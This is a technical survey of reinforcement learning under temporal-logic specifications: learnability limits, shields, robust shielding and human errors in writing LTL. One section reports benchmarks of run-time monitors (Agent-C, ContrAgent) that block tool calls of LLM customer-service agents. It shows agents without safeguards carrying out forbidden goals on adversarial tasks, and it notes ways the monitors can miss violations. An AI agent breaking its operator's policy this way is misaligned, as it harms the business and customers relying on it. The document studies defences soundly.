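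A restraining bolt rewards the agent for satisfying the formula, whereas a shield blocks forbidden actions. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent with a restraining bolt can learn an optimal policy from its own state and the automaton states alone. The proof assumes that whatever else the bolt can sense has no further influence on what happens next. They infer this from the way the automaton updates, but the inference does not hold in general. If the bolt can sense that a door is locked but the agent cannot, and the automaton does not record it, then the best action depends on something the agent never learns.

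Some recent work, such as *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), replaces discounted reward with average reward per step, which suits tasks that continue indefinitely. Rewarding every accepting transition would bring back the gambling problem, so the translation cannot be that simple. Brindise and colleagues credit Le and colleagues (2024) with showing that reward machines for LTL can have asymptotic guarantees. This means that the agent approaches the best policy as its experience grows without limit, but not that anyone can tell when to stop training.

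### What no learner can guarantee

The usual standard for a guarantee after finite training is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. Yang and colleagues also require the number of sampled steps to stay below a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. This bound must not depend on the environment's transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

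An LTL formula is learnable in this sense, across all environments, if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is satisfied. This excludes both G ¬wet and F office.

The proof relies on two environments, here called M1 and M2, each with three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g and must eventually reach h. In M1, action a1 takes it from g to h with probability p, and action a2 takes it from g to q with probability p. Otherwise it stays in g. The agent cannot leave q. M2 is the same except that the two actions are swapped. In either environment, an agent reaches h with probability 1 if it keeps choosing the action that can lead there, and never reaches h if it keeps choosing the other.

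Until the agent has seen an exit from g, M1 and M2 look identical to it, and it can only guess. The chance of seeing an exit in N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. The last column below adds half of the remaining cases, because a guess is right half the time.

| p | Steps N | Chance of seeing an exit | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 63% | 82% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1% | 50.5% |
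| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 63% | 82% |

To be right with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) steps. For 90% confidence, that is about 1,600 steps when p is 0.001 and about 161,000 when p is 0.00001. More training always helps, but for any number of steps the designer chooses, there is some p for which it is far too small. The agent cannot discover that it is in such an environment, because all it sees is g.

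A deadline removes the problem, because a rare exit matters only if the formula sets no time limit for finding it. If the agent must reach h within 100 steps and p is 0.00001, even the right action succeeds only about 0.1% of the time. The wrong action is within 0.001 of optimal, so a guess is good enough for any ε above 0.001.

The same argument, with the same two environments, applies to the safety formula G ¬q, "never enter q". Yang and colleagues extend it to every other non-finitary formula by showing that each has a trace that can repeat a loop any number of times while a later event could still change whether the formula is satisfied. They put the loop in g and the event after the rare exit. The proof holds even if the learner can sample any state and action, so better exploration would not help.

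They also tested existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues. In the environments above, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and counted the steps needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy. For every algorithm, the number rose steeply as p fell. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a learner may well find an excellent policy in an ordinary environment, but without further knowledge no one can say how likely it is to have done so.

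### Ways round the theorem

One way is to know more about the environment. The delivery robot's moves always succeed, and if the robot knows this, it can learn everything about the floor by trying each of its 18 possible moves once. In a random environment, a known lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities helps in a similar way, since the learner can use it to work out how long to wait before concluding that an exit does not exist.

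Perez and colleagues base a guarantee for all of LTL on the ε-recurrence time. Any run in a finite environment under a fixed policy eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps visiting and never leaves. The ε-recurrence time is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of such a set twice. By then, its behaviour so far is a good indication of how it will behave forever.

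The algorithm requires the recurrence time as an input. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats any action it has tried too few times as if it led straight to success. The best policy under this optimistic model therefore tends to lead the agent toward these actions. The algorithm runs that policy, updates its counts, and stops when the policy no longer leads to actions it has tried too few times. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the parameters, if the recurrence time is included among them.

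Perez and colleagues give a formula that bounds the recurrence time for a designer who knows only the smallest non-zero transition probability. The bound can be very large. It is about 36 million steps for six states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1. A designer who overestimates the smallest probability loses the guarantee, and the training data may not reveal the mistake.

Another way is to change the logic. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues introduced, every temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at each step. G g ("always g") then means that g holds for a random number of steps, 10 on average if the chance of expiry is 0.1. For example, one action might keep the agent in a good state for ever, while another lets it slip out with probability 0.001 per step. In ordinary LTL, these actions satisfy G g with probabilities 1 and 0, and no finite number of trials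 can establish that a slip is impossible rather than rare. In geometric LTL with an average window of 10 steps, the probabilities are 1 and about 0.99, so a learner that confuses the two actions lowers its probability of satisfying the formula by only about 0.01.

The drawback of this forgiveness is that an agent that is certain to slip eventually now scores 99%. With an average window of 1,000 steps, its score drops to about 50%, but the designer has to choose the window. Littman and colleagues proposed the logic so that a task would mean the same thing in every environment. It avoids the trade-off between rewards and penalties, but how long "always" needs to last still depends on the task and the environment.

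In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Yang, Littman and Carbin follow their earlier theorem with a general account of which objectives can be learned. They consider any objective that assigns a score to each infinite trace. Such an objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable in terms of samples, and that every computable one is also PAC-learnable in terms of computation. Unlike in the earlier theorem, the bound need not be polynomial.

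Discounted reward meets the condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 0.1 in total. F office does not meet it, because two traces can agree for a million steps and still score 0 and 1 if only one of them reaches the office afterwards. Yang and colleagues show that reward machines, geometric LTL and the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues all meet the condition. Bozkurt and colleagues' objective approaches true LTL as its settings approach their limits. A designer can have a guarantee for any fixed setting, but how close that setting must be to the limit before the learned policy also satisfies the formula depends on the unknown probabilities.

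Other guarantees cover performance during training. Regret is the total amount by which an agent has fallen short of the best policy so far. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) presents the first algorithm for LTL whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. It begins with reach-avoid tasks and gives each episode a deadline, so that a slow episode cannot hold up learning indefinitely. This regret is measured over episodes, whereas the theorem is about the number of steps. In M1 or M2, a single episode that lasts until the agent leaves g reveals the right action, but when p is 0.00001 that episode takes 100,000 steps on average.

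### How well learned policies do in practice

Most of the methods above train one policy for one formula. Recent research aims instead for a single policy that can follow formulas it was not trained on. A prominent example is DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025), which uses the formula's automaton to find a sequence of subgoals, each with something to reach and something to avoid on the way. A neural network turns the sequence into a list of numbers, which the policy takes as input along with its observations.

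*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepLTL with four other methods. The benchmark has 19 variants of a few basic environments: a grid of letters, a plane with coloured zones in which a simulated robot drives or walks, and a robot arm that must reach some regions and avoid others. It tests each method on formulas similar to those in its training and on formulas with unfamiliar or longer structures. The table gives the results for the coloured zones, averaged over five training runs with 100 trajectories each.

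| Method | Success, familiar | Violation, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Violation, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 21% | 4% | 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 9% | 63% | 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 6% | 69% | 15% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 9% | 71% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 1% | 96% | 1% |

Success and violation rates do not add up to 100% because some trajectories run out of time without satisfying or violating the formula. LTL2Action, the oldest of the five methods, timed out on more than half of the unfamiliar formulas. GenZ-LTL, which treats avoidance as a hard constraint, did best throughout. Guo and colleagues developed GenZ-LTL themselves, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

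Safety violations became much more common when the task had no end. In the grid of letters, DeepLTL violated the safety part of unfamiliar finite tasks in 3% of trajectories. When the task was to keep returning to five letters forever while avoiding six others, DeepLTL violated safety in 37% of trajectories and GCRL-LTL in 56%. Both methods decide whether an action is safe enough by comparing an estimate with a threshold, and Guo and colleagues point out that the right threshold may vary between formulas.

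Guo and colleagues also increased the number of letters to avoid on the way to each target. Each added letter closes off some of the routes to the target, and success fell for every method, including GenZ-LTL. Violations also rose substantially for the methods that do not model safety explicitly.

Ansarifard and colleagues found a similar tension in networks that learn only from recorded episodes. During training, the network generates sample trajectories, and a probabilistic version of the automaton estimates how likely these are to satisfy the formula. A low estimate adds a penalty, weighted by α, to the training objective. The method uses this penalty instead of a reward for reaching an accepting state.

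The Decision Transformer's behaviour changed abruptly as α, the weight on the formula, increased. It hit a bomb in every episode when α was between 0 and 0.4. At 0.6 its policy was safe but useless, and at 0.8 it was successful. Both policies appeared again when the formula also included F goal. The results are averages over three training runs in one small grid world, so the weights at which behaviour changed may not carry over to other tasks.

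For the Trajectory Transformer, the choice of formula mattered more. Training with G ¬bomb made it hit fewer bombs, but training with G ¬bomb ∧ F goal left the share of episodes ending on a bomb at 65%. The small gain on the longer formula therefore came entirely from reaching the goal more often.

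## How can a safety rule be enforced while an agent acts?

An agent that learns by trial and error often discovers a forbidden state by entering it. Even after training, agents can still violate safety rules, as *SpecRLBench* showed. A shield is a separate component that checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocks or replaces any action after which it could no longer guarantee the safety rule. Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for systems that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents, so that the rule holds during and after training.

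### Building a shield

The designer supplies a safety rule and an abstraction of the environment, which is a coarse, finite model of what the environment might do after each action. Software translates the rule into a safety automaton, which reads labels and actions and must never leave its safe states. The abstraction needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include every relevant behaviour of the real environment.

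The software then combines the two into a safety game, which treats the environment as an opponent. In each round, the environment chooses an observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the automaton ever leaves its safe states. The winning region is the set of game states from which the agent can ensure it never loses, whatever the environment does. To compute it, the software starts with all the safe states and removes any from which the agent cannot guarantee staying in the set. Each removal may leave another state without a safe action, so the software repeats the check until nothing changes. The shield allows an action only if it keeps the game in the winning region.

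Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Solving a game with 602 states produces this limit, which the rules do not state.

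### The delivery robot's winning region

The delivery robot has two safety rules, G ¬wet and G ¬staff. The wet cell and the staff rooms are therefore unsafe, which leaves the dock, the hall and the office as candidates for the winning region. The robot's moves always succeed and it may stay where it is, so it can remain safe for ever in any of the three. The winning region is {dock, hall, office}.

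| Cell | Moves the shield allows | Moves the shield blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | stay, go to hall | none |
| Hall | stay, go to dock | go to wet cell, go to staff room A |
| Office | stay | go to wet cell, go to staff room B |

The office belongs to the region because a robot already there could stay. But the shield blocks every way in, so from the dock the shielded robot can reach only the hall. It stays safe but never delivers anything. More training cannot help, because no policy that the shield permits earns the reward for delivery.

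The shield does not detect this conflict because F office is not a safety property and is therefore left out of the game. The designer can expose the conflict by adding a deadline, such as "reach the office by step 4". The whole specification then becomes a safety property, and the game has to count steps. Every route that meets the deadline breaks a prohibition, so the starting state is outside the winning region and no shield exists.

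An unfavourable environment can also make a shield impossible, even without a deadline. Suppose the hall floor is so slippery that the robot may slide into the wet cell whatever it does there. The first pass removes the hall from the region. The second pass keeps the dock only because the robot can wait there. If the robot has to leave because other robots need the dock, the second pass removes the dock too, and no shield exists.

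When the start is outside the region, the list of safe actions may be empty immediately, or it may become empty later, depending on what the environment does. The specification is then unrealizable, meaning that no strategy can guarantee it against everything the abstraction allows. The real environment may not do everything the abstraction allows. If the designer marked the hall as slippery only because nobody had checked the floor, a more accurate abstraction could put the dock inside the region.

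### Removing or replacing actions

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If it acts after, the agent can choose any action, and the shield replaces only unsafe choices with safe ones. The second arrangement also works for an agent that has already been trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

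When the shield replaces an action the agent proposed, the designer can train the agent either by punishing the proposal or by crediting it with the reward the substitute earned. With the second option, the delivery robot might propose the wet corridor at every step in the hall and never learn to avoid it, because the shield keeps replacing the proposal with "stay". Punishment does not guarantee that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions either, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running after training in both cases.

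They also prove that a shield interferes as little as its information permits. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. Learning algorithms keep their usual convergence guarantees because the environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP. For these guarantees to hold, the agent must in general be able to see the shield's internal state as well as its own.

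The 2017 experiments covered two small grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Every reported time for computing a shield was two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, whereas the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the run. Shielded agents usually learned faster, but the shield made no difference to the score in Seaquest.

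In the larger grid world, the agent could rank actions, and the shield took the first safe one. Only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path. The abstractions for both grid worlds were exact, which a designer cannot expect outside a simulation.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies only if the real environment stays within the abstraction. Anything that happens outside the abstraction counts as a win for the agent in the game, since otherwise no shield could ever exist. The shield therefore permits every action from then on. For example, if the delivery robot's map marks the hall as dry but a burst pipe makes it wet, the shield stops protecting the robot.

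Correct labels matter as much, because a wet cell without its *wet* label would belong to the winning region.

### Cautious learning with a local view

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) presents a method that needs less advance knowledge. The agent starts with a possibly wrong belief about where its actions lead, and it can see the labels of states within a fixed distance. It uses both to estimate the probability that each action will lead to an unsafe state within a few steps, and rules out actions whose risk reaches a chosen threshold. The remaining actions form what Hasanbeig and colleagues call a safe padding around the agent.

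In an unfamiliar state, the agent may take only the safest of these actions, and it looks ahead as far as it can see. As it revisits the state and corrects its beliefs, it may choose from more actions and looks less far ahead. Meanwhile, a separate learner uses Q-learning to satisfy an LTL formula.

In one test, the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe cells on a slippery 20 × 20 grid. The padding reduced the share of training episodes that ended in an unsafe cell from 36% to zero, and the number of episodes needed for learning from 500 to 170. In a version of Pacman with more than 80,000 states, it reduced the failure rate over 20,000 episodes from 53% to 11%.

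The perfect score on the bridge is weak evidence of how the method would perform in unknown environments. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose a risk threshold of 0.82, close to the 85% chance that a move goes as intended, and an observation distance of two cells to match the bridge. They advise more conservative settings in practice. The Pacman result also shows that the method reduces the risk of violation but does not eliminate it.

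### Shields from uncertain probabilities

A shield that treats the environment as an opponent has to guard against every violation, however rare. In a random environment this can rule out almost every action, so some shields instead keep the probability of violation below a limit p. They require the environment's transition probabilities, and estimates from data can be wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval and plans for the worst values in those intervals.

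Suppose the delivery robot tries a move many times and never slips. A 95% confidence interval of the kind they use still allows for a slip probability of up to 31% after 10 tries, 3.6% after 100 and 0.37% after 1,000. If a slip would break the rule and p is 1%, the shield can simply allow the move after 1,000 clean tries. After 100, it can let the robot choose the move only at random, with a probability of at most about 0.28 (since 0.28 × 3.6% is about 1%), and only if the alternative is completely safe. (The real intervals have to be wider, because the confidence level covers all transitions together.)

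The shield tracks the remaining risk as a violation budget, which starts at 1% for the robot. A move with a worst-case slip probability of 0.37% leaves about 0.63% if the robot does not slip, and a second such move leaves about 0.27%. That is too little to allow a third such move outright, but the shield can still let the robot choose it at random with a probability of up to about 0.7. Restricting the probabilities of the agent's actions in this way is less severe than limiting it to a list of permitted actions.

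Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits keeps the probability of violation at or below p. The proof assumes a finite safety abstraction. The designer cannot tell from data alone that a transition is impossible, so they must also know either which transitions exist or a lower limit on their probabilities. The learning guarantees for full LTL have the same requirement.

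The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and an overall confidence of 95%. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. Shields based on single best estimates often allowed more reward but frequently missed that level with small or moderate samples. In the slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed. With more data, the robust shields allowed rewards close to those under a shield built from the true probabilities.

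Each measured safety rate came from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the measurements are much less precise than the theorem's guarantee. The samples came from a simulator in which the researchers could try every action in every state. The guarantee therefore does not cover data collection, which could be dangerous on a real robot.

### Agents that call tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that looks up an order or issues a refund. Its trace is the sequence of these calls, so "authenticate the customer before opening the order" is a natural temporal rule. Of the 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 13 use temporal logic as their formal basis, four use graphs or automata, four use theorem proving, and one uses a probabilistic model. Nine rely on heuristics or a mixture of methods, such as a second language model acting as judge.

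Classical verification usually starts from a complete program or plan. A language model produces its plan piece by piece and partly at random, so there may be no complete plan to check. Fifteen of the studies use checks before execution, but most of these checks need a finite workflow specified in advance. Eight use run-time checks, which suit an improvising agent but cannot cover actions it has not yet generated.

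*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a run-time checker called Agent-C. Its rules can compare data between calls, for example to require that a file was opened before the agent reads that same file. They can also use the tools' records. In a retail example, the agent may open an order only after an authentication call has returned the identity of the order's owner.

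When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. A solver then searches for a continuation of the trace that satisfies all the rules. If it finds one, the call goes ahead; otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can back up to the start of the tool's name and regenerate from there, while with closed models it has to prompt again. A theorem guarantees that each accepted call leaves at least one compliant continuation, so the trace never becomes a bad prefix.

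This is a weaker condition than staying in a winning region, because the solver can assume that everything outside the agent's control will go well. Suppose one rule requires the agent to open the order at some point after it registers a complaint, and the authentication rule above also applies. Agent-C would let the agent register the complaint first, since the customer might authenticate later. If the customer never does, the agent cannot satisfy both rules. A shield that treated the customer as an opponent would require authentication before the complaint.

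Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each setting, where the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks it completed while following the policy. Harm is the share of adversarial tasks in which it carried out the forbidden goal. The table gives the retail results.

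| Model and safeguard | Conformance, ordinary | Utility | Conformance, adversarial | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93% | 77% | 24% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5, none | 92% | 71% | 71% | 4% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 38% | 26% | 71% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 67% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 98% | 2% |
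| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 0% |

DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call, and AgentSpec applies hand-written rules. Agent-C's perfect conformance follows from the theorem, given that the encoded rules match the policy, so the utility results are more informative. Utility rose even though calls were blocked, partly because a task counts as a failure if an unguarded agent completes it by breaking the policy. On the airline tasks, the gains for the two closed models were 2 and 5 percentage points, and with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec scored slightly higher than Agent-C (39% against 36%). With that model, Agent-C also made ordinary tasks about 44% slower than they were without a safeguard.

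*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey, describes a different study of τ-bench with much worse results. The study's monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they went on to other unsafe actions. The survey calls this loss the "verifier tax" and notes that the evidence for it comes from one study, whose monitor it classes as heuristic. The difference in results suggests that the loss depends heavily on how complete the rules are and on what the agent does after a refusal.

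### Contracts for tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, whose rules are written in LTLf, the finite-trace variant of LTL. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For instance, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit. If something goes wrong, the operator can see whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. Before a call runs, simple code checks it without using a language model. The code determines which basic statements are true of the call, such as "this is a refund" or "the amount is at most $42", and updates each contract.

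Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, which gives customer-service agents explicit procedures to follow in seven domains. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and ran 40 tasks per domain. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks it did not complete.

| Safeguard | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
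| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The difference was largest for complicated procedures. On tasks with ten or more constraints, an agent with the procedure in its prompt completed 18% of what it was allowed to do, while an agent using ContrAgent completed 100%. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the safety rate was 45% with prompting and stayed at 98% with ContrAgent, though ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68%. Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent began as a version of that company's open-source software, so an independent test would be valuable.

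ContrAgent uses a simpler logic than Agent-C, and its checks take less computation. It stores what remains of each formula and simplifies it after every event, so the computation per check does not grow with the length of the trace. However, this method can detect a violation later than the first bad prefix, and a system meant to block actions may by then have run the call that made the violation inevitable.

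Agent-C and ContrAgent both depend on accurate information, much as a shield depends on accurate labels. Agent-C requires that no other process change the tools' records while it checks them. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately, and it cannot detect harm that lies in the wording of a message rather than the structure of a call.

### When every action is blocked

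A shield that starts inside its winning region never runs out of safe actions, as long as the abstraction is sound. Robust shields similarly guarantee that some permitted continuation exists after any permitted history. When these methods cannot provide such a guarantee, they fail to produce a shield, so the problem is found before the agent starts. The other systems can run out of safe actions in the middle of a task.

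Safe padding has no rule for what to do when no action is allowed, which can happen at the first step. Suppose the delivery robot is at its dock, has correct beliefs and can see two cells. The published formula calculates an action's risk as if the robot will make the worst possible choices afterwards. Staying at the dock therefore has a risk of 1, because the robot could next go to the hall and then into the wet cell. Going to the hall also has a risk of 1, so no action is allowed.

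Agent-C tries a fixed number of times to obtain a compliant call. If it fails, it issues a call that only records an error, which the model receives on its next turn. In one test, the agent could not send a refund to the account the customer wanted, and it passed the case to a human. If the model tries to finish before making a required call, Agent-C ends the session with an error status. The guarantee of compliance does not cover such sessions.

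ContrAgent rejects the call and reports which contract the call would break. Depending on the contract, it can also suggest a safe alternative or refer the decision to a person. The agent might not use this information. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after a block, although it could have.

Because ContrAgent checks each contract separately, two contracts can together leave an agent with no permitted call. Suppose one requires an email immediately after every refund, and another forbids all emails. A refund breaks neither contract, so ContrAgent allows it. After that, an email violates the second contract and any other call violates the first. ContrAgent's advance check for conflicts would not find this pair, since an agent that never issues a refund satisfies both. Agent-C cannot express "immediately after", but if the first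 rule allowed the email at any later time, Agent-C would block the refund, because it tests all the rules together and no continuation would satisfy both.

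## How well do people write and read these formulas?

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found that people read LTL formulas fairly well but often write the wrong one. Learning agents, shields and run-time checkers all work from the formula they receive, so a mistake in it passes straight into the agent's behaviour. The researchers began the study after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a research talk. The introduction contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the logic.

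### Raw formulas, patterns and structured English

The most direct way to write a specification is to type the formula. Some software uses English words instead of the letters G, F, X and U, such as *always*, *eventually*, *after* and *until* in Electrum, a language for modelling software. These words can mislead, because "after" joins two clauses in English, while Electrum's *after* applies only to what follows it.

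Greenman and colleagues asked students to write a formula requiring that whenever a red light is on, it goes off in the next state and comes on again in the state after that. One student wrote "always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)". Electrum treated the space before each *after* as "and", so the formula required the light to be both on and off at every step. Electrum accepted the formula without reporting a problem. The maintainers of Alloy, the tool that Electrum extends, have since agreed to change the rule so that such formulas produce a syntax error.

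A catalogue of patterns saves users from composing formulas themselves. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett compiled the best-known one in the late 1990s from industrial and academic examples. The user chooses a kind of requirement, such as "this never happens", and a scope, such as "before that happens", and fills in the blanks. "Never wet before the office" then becomes F office → (¬wet U office), where → means "if … then". The user still has to know what the pattern means. This rule applies only if the robot reaches the office, so a robot that gets wet and never arrives satisfies the formula.

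Claudio Menghi and others drew up a similar catalogue for robot missions from hundreds of requirements written in ordinary language. It distinguishes missions that are easy to confuse. "Go to staff room A, then the office" could be written as F(a ∧ F office), where *a* means being in room A, but this formula also allows an earlier visit to the office. Adding ¬office U a rules that out. Declare, a language for business processes, offers templates that users draw as links between activities, and each template has a corresponding formula.

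Structured English is a fixed set of sentence forms that software translates into formulas by rule. The same sentence always gives the same formula, which a language model's translation does not guarantee, but the user has to learn which sentences the grammar allows. LTLMoP, a toolkit for planning robot missions, uses structured English and can also help explain why a mission fails.

Natural English wording is available only for common shapes of formula. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes software that translates formulas into English, using phrases inspired by Dwyer's patterns where it can. For example, G(α → F β) becomes "whenever α holds, eventually β will hold". When no pattern matches, the software translates symbol by symbol, and F(n → G z) becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds".

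### One sentence, three formulas

Suppose someone tells the delivery robot, "Stay at the dock until the parcel is loaded." With two more atomic propositions, *dock* and *loaded*, the sentence has at least three translations:

- dock U loaded: the parcel must eventually arrive, and the robot must be at the dock at every step before it does. After that, the robot may stay or go.
- (dock U loaded) ∨ G dock: the same, except that the parcel may never arrive, in which case the robot stays at the dock for ever.
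- dock U (loaded ∧ ¬dock): the robot must eventually leave, carrying the parcel.

| Trace | dock U loaded | (dock U loaded) ∨ G dock | dock U (loaded ∧ ¬dock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {dock}, {dock}, {dock}, … | false | true | false |
| {dock}, {dock, loaded}, {dock, loaded}, … | true | true | false |
| {dock}, {dock, loaded}, {loaded}, … | true | true | true |

Under the first formula, the robot fails if nobody ever loads a parcel, even though it can't control whether anyone does. The person who gave the instruction probably meant the second or the third.

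In English, context often determines whether "until" implies that the earlier state ends. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) compares two sentences. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" leaves open whether the robot then goes, while "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops. LTL's "until" has only the first sense, leaving open whether the earlier state continues.

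### Four rounds of questions

Greenman and colleagues ran their study in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course at a US university wrote translation questions and answered one another's, which gave the researchers questions that people tended to get wrong. In the second, 57 students who had had four lectures, a lab and two assignments on LTL answered 19 questions. In the third, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, most of them in formal verification, answered nine questions each. In the fourth, 11 students answered aloud while a researcher listened for the reasoning behind each mistake.

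Participants translated formulas into English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and decided whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. Most questions concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights. The table shows the share of wrong answers in the two translation tasks.

| Task | Students, round 2 | Researchers, round 3 | Students, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
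| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Some of the wrong formulas are due more to ambiguous questions than to mistakes by the people answering them. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on now or later, which is F blue, or that it switches from off to on. In round 2 the researchers marked 18 formulas as correct under a reasonable reading that they hadn't intended, and they reworded some questions before round 3.

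They sorted the rest into misconceptions. Two of these concern "until", and the dock example shows both. People with the "Weak U" misconception think dock U loaded allows the parcel never to arrive, so they would accept the first trace in the table above. Half the students in round 2 and nine of the 11 in round 4 showed this misconception when they translated formulas into English. People with the "Exclusive U" misconception think the left-hand side must become false when the right-hand side becomes true, so they would reject the second trace.

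The table below gives the other main misconceptions, transferred to the delivery robot. For "Bad State Index", *alarm* means that an alarm is sounding.

| Misconception | Formula needed | Formula written | Trace that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit G: leaves out "always" | G ¬wet | ¬wet | { }, { }, {wet}, … satisfies only the written formula |
| Implicit F: leaves out "eventually" | F office | office | { }, { }, { }, {office}, … satisfies only the needed formula |
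| Other Implicit: assumes F picks out the first occasion | ¬office U (office ∧ X G ¬office) | F(office ∧ X G ¬office) | {office}, { }, {office}, { }, { }, … satisfies only the written formula |
| Bad State Quantification: adds or swaps G, F or U | dock U loaded | (G dock) U loaded | {dock}, {dock, loaded}, {loaded}, … satisfies only the needed formula |
| Bad State Index: puts a condition at the wrong step | G(alarm → X dock) | G(alarm → dock) | {alarm}, {dock}, {dock}, … satisfies only the needed formula |

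Implicit G was the most common error in written formulas in every round. The formula in the third row is meant to express "be in the office at exactly one step", but it constrains only the last visit and permits any number before it. Four answers from researchers in round 3 had this flaw, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

All the students came from one course with one instructor, and none of them were using LTL for a real task. In practice, someone writing a formula might run a solver on it and catch some of these errors. But the questions were very simple, and longer specifications give people more chances to make mistakes.

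### Finite traces and expert audiences

A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), added more than 3,000 answers from five surveys. Three covered both standard LTL and LTLf, its finite-trace variant, and went to two classes at a UK university and to people at a symposium on LTLf in artificial intelligence. The other two went to a US class on embedded systems, first when the students had only a textbook and then after the subject came up in a lecture.

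| Group | People | Wrong when matching traces | Wrong when describing formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK class, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| UK class, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US class, textbook only | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| US class, after lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

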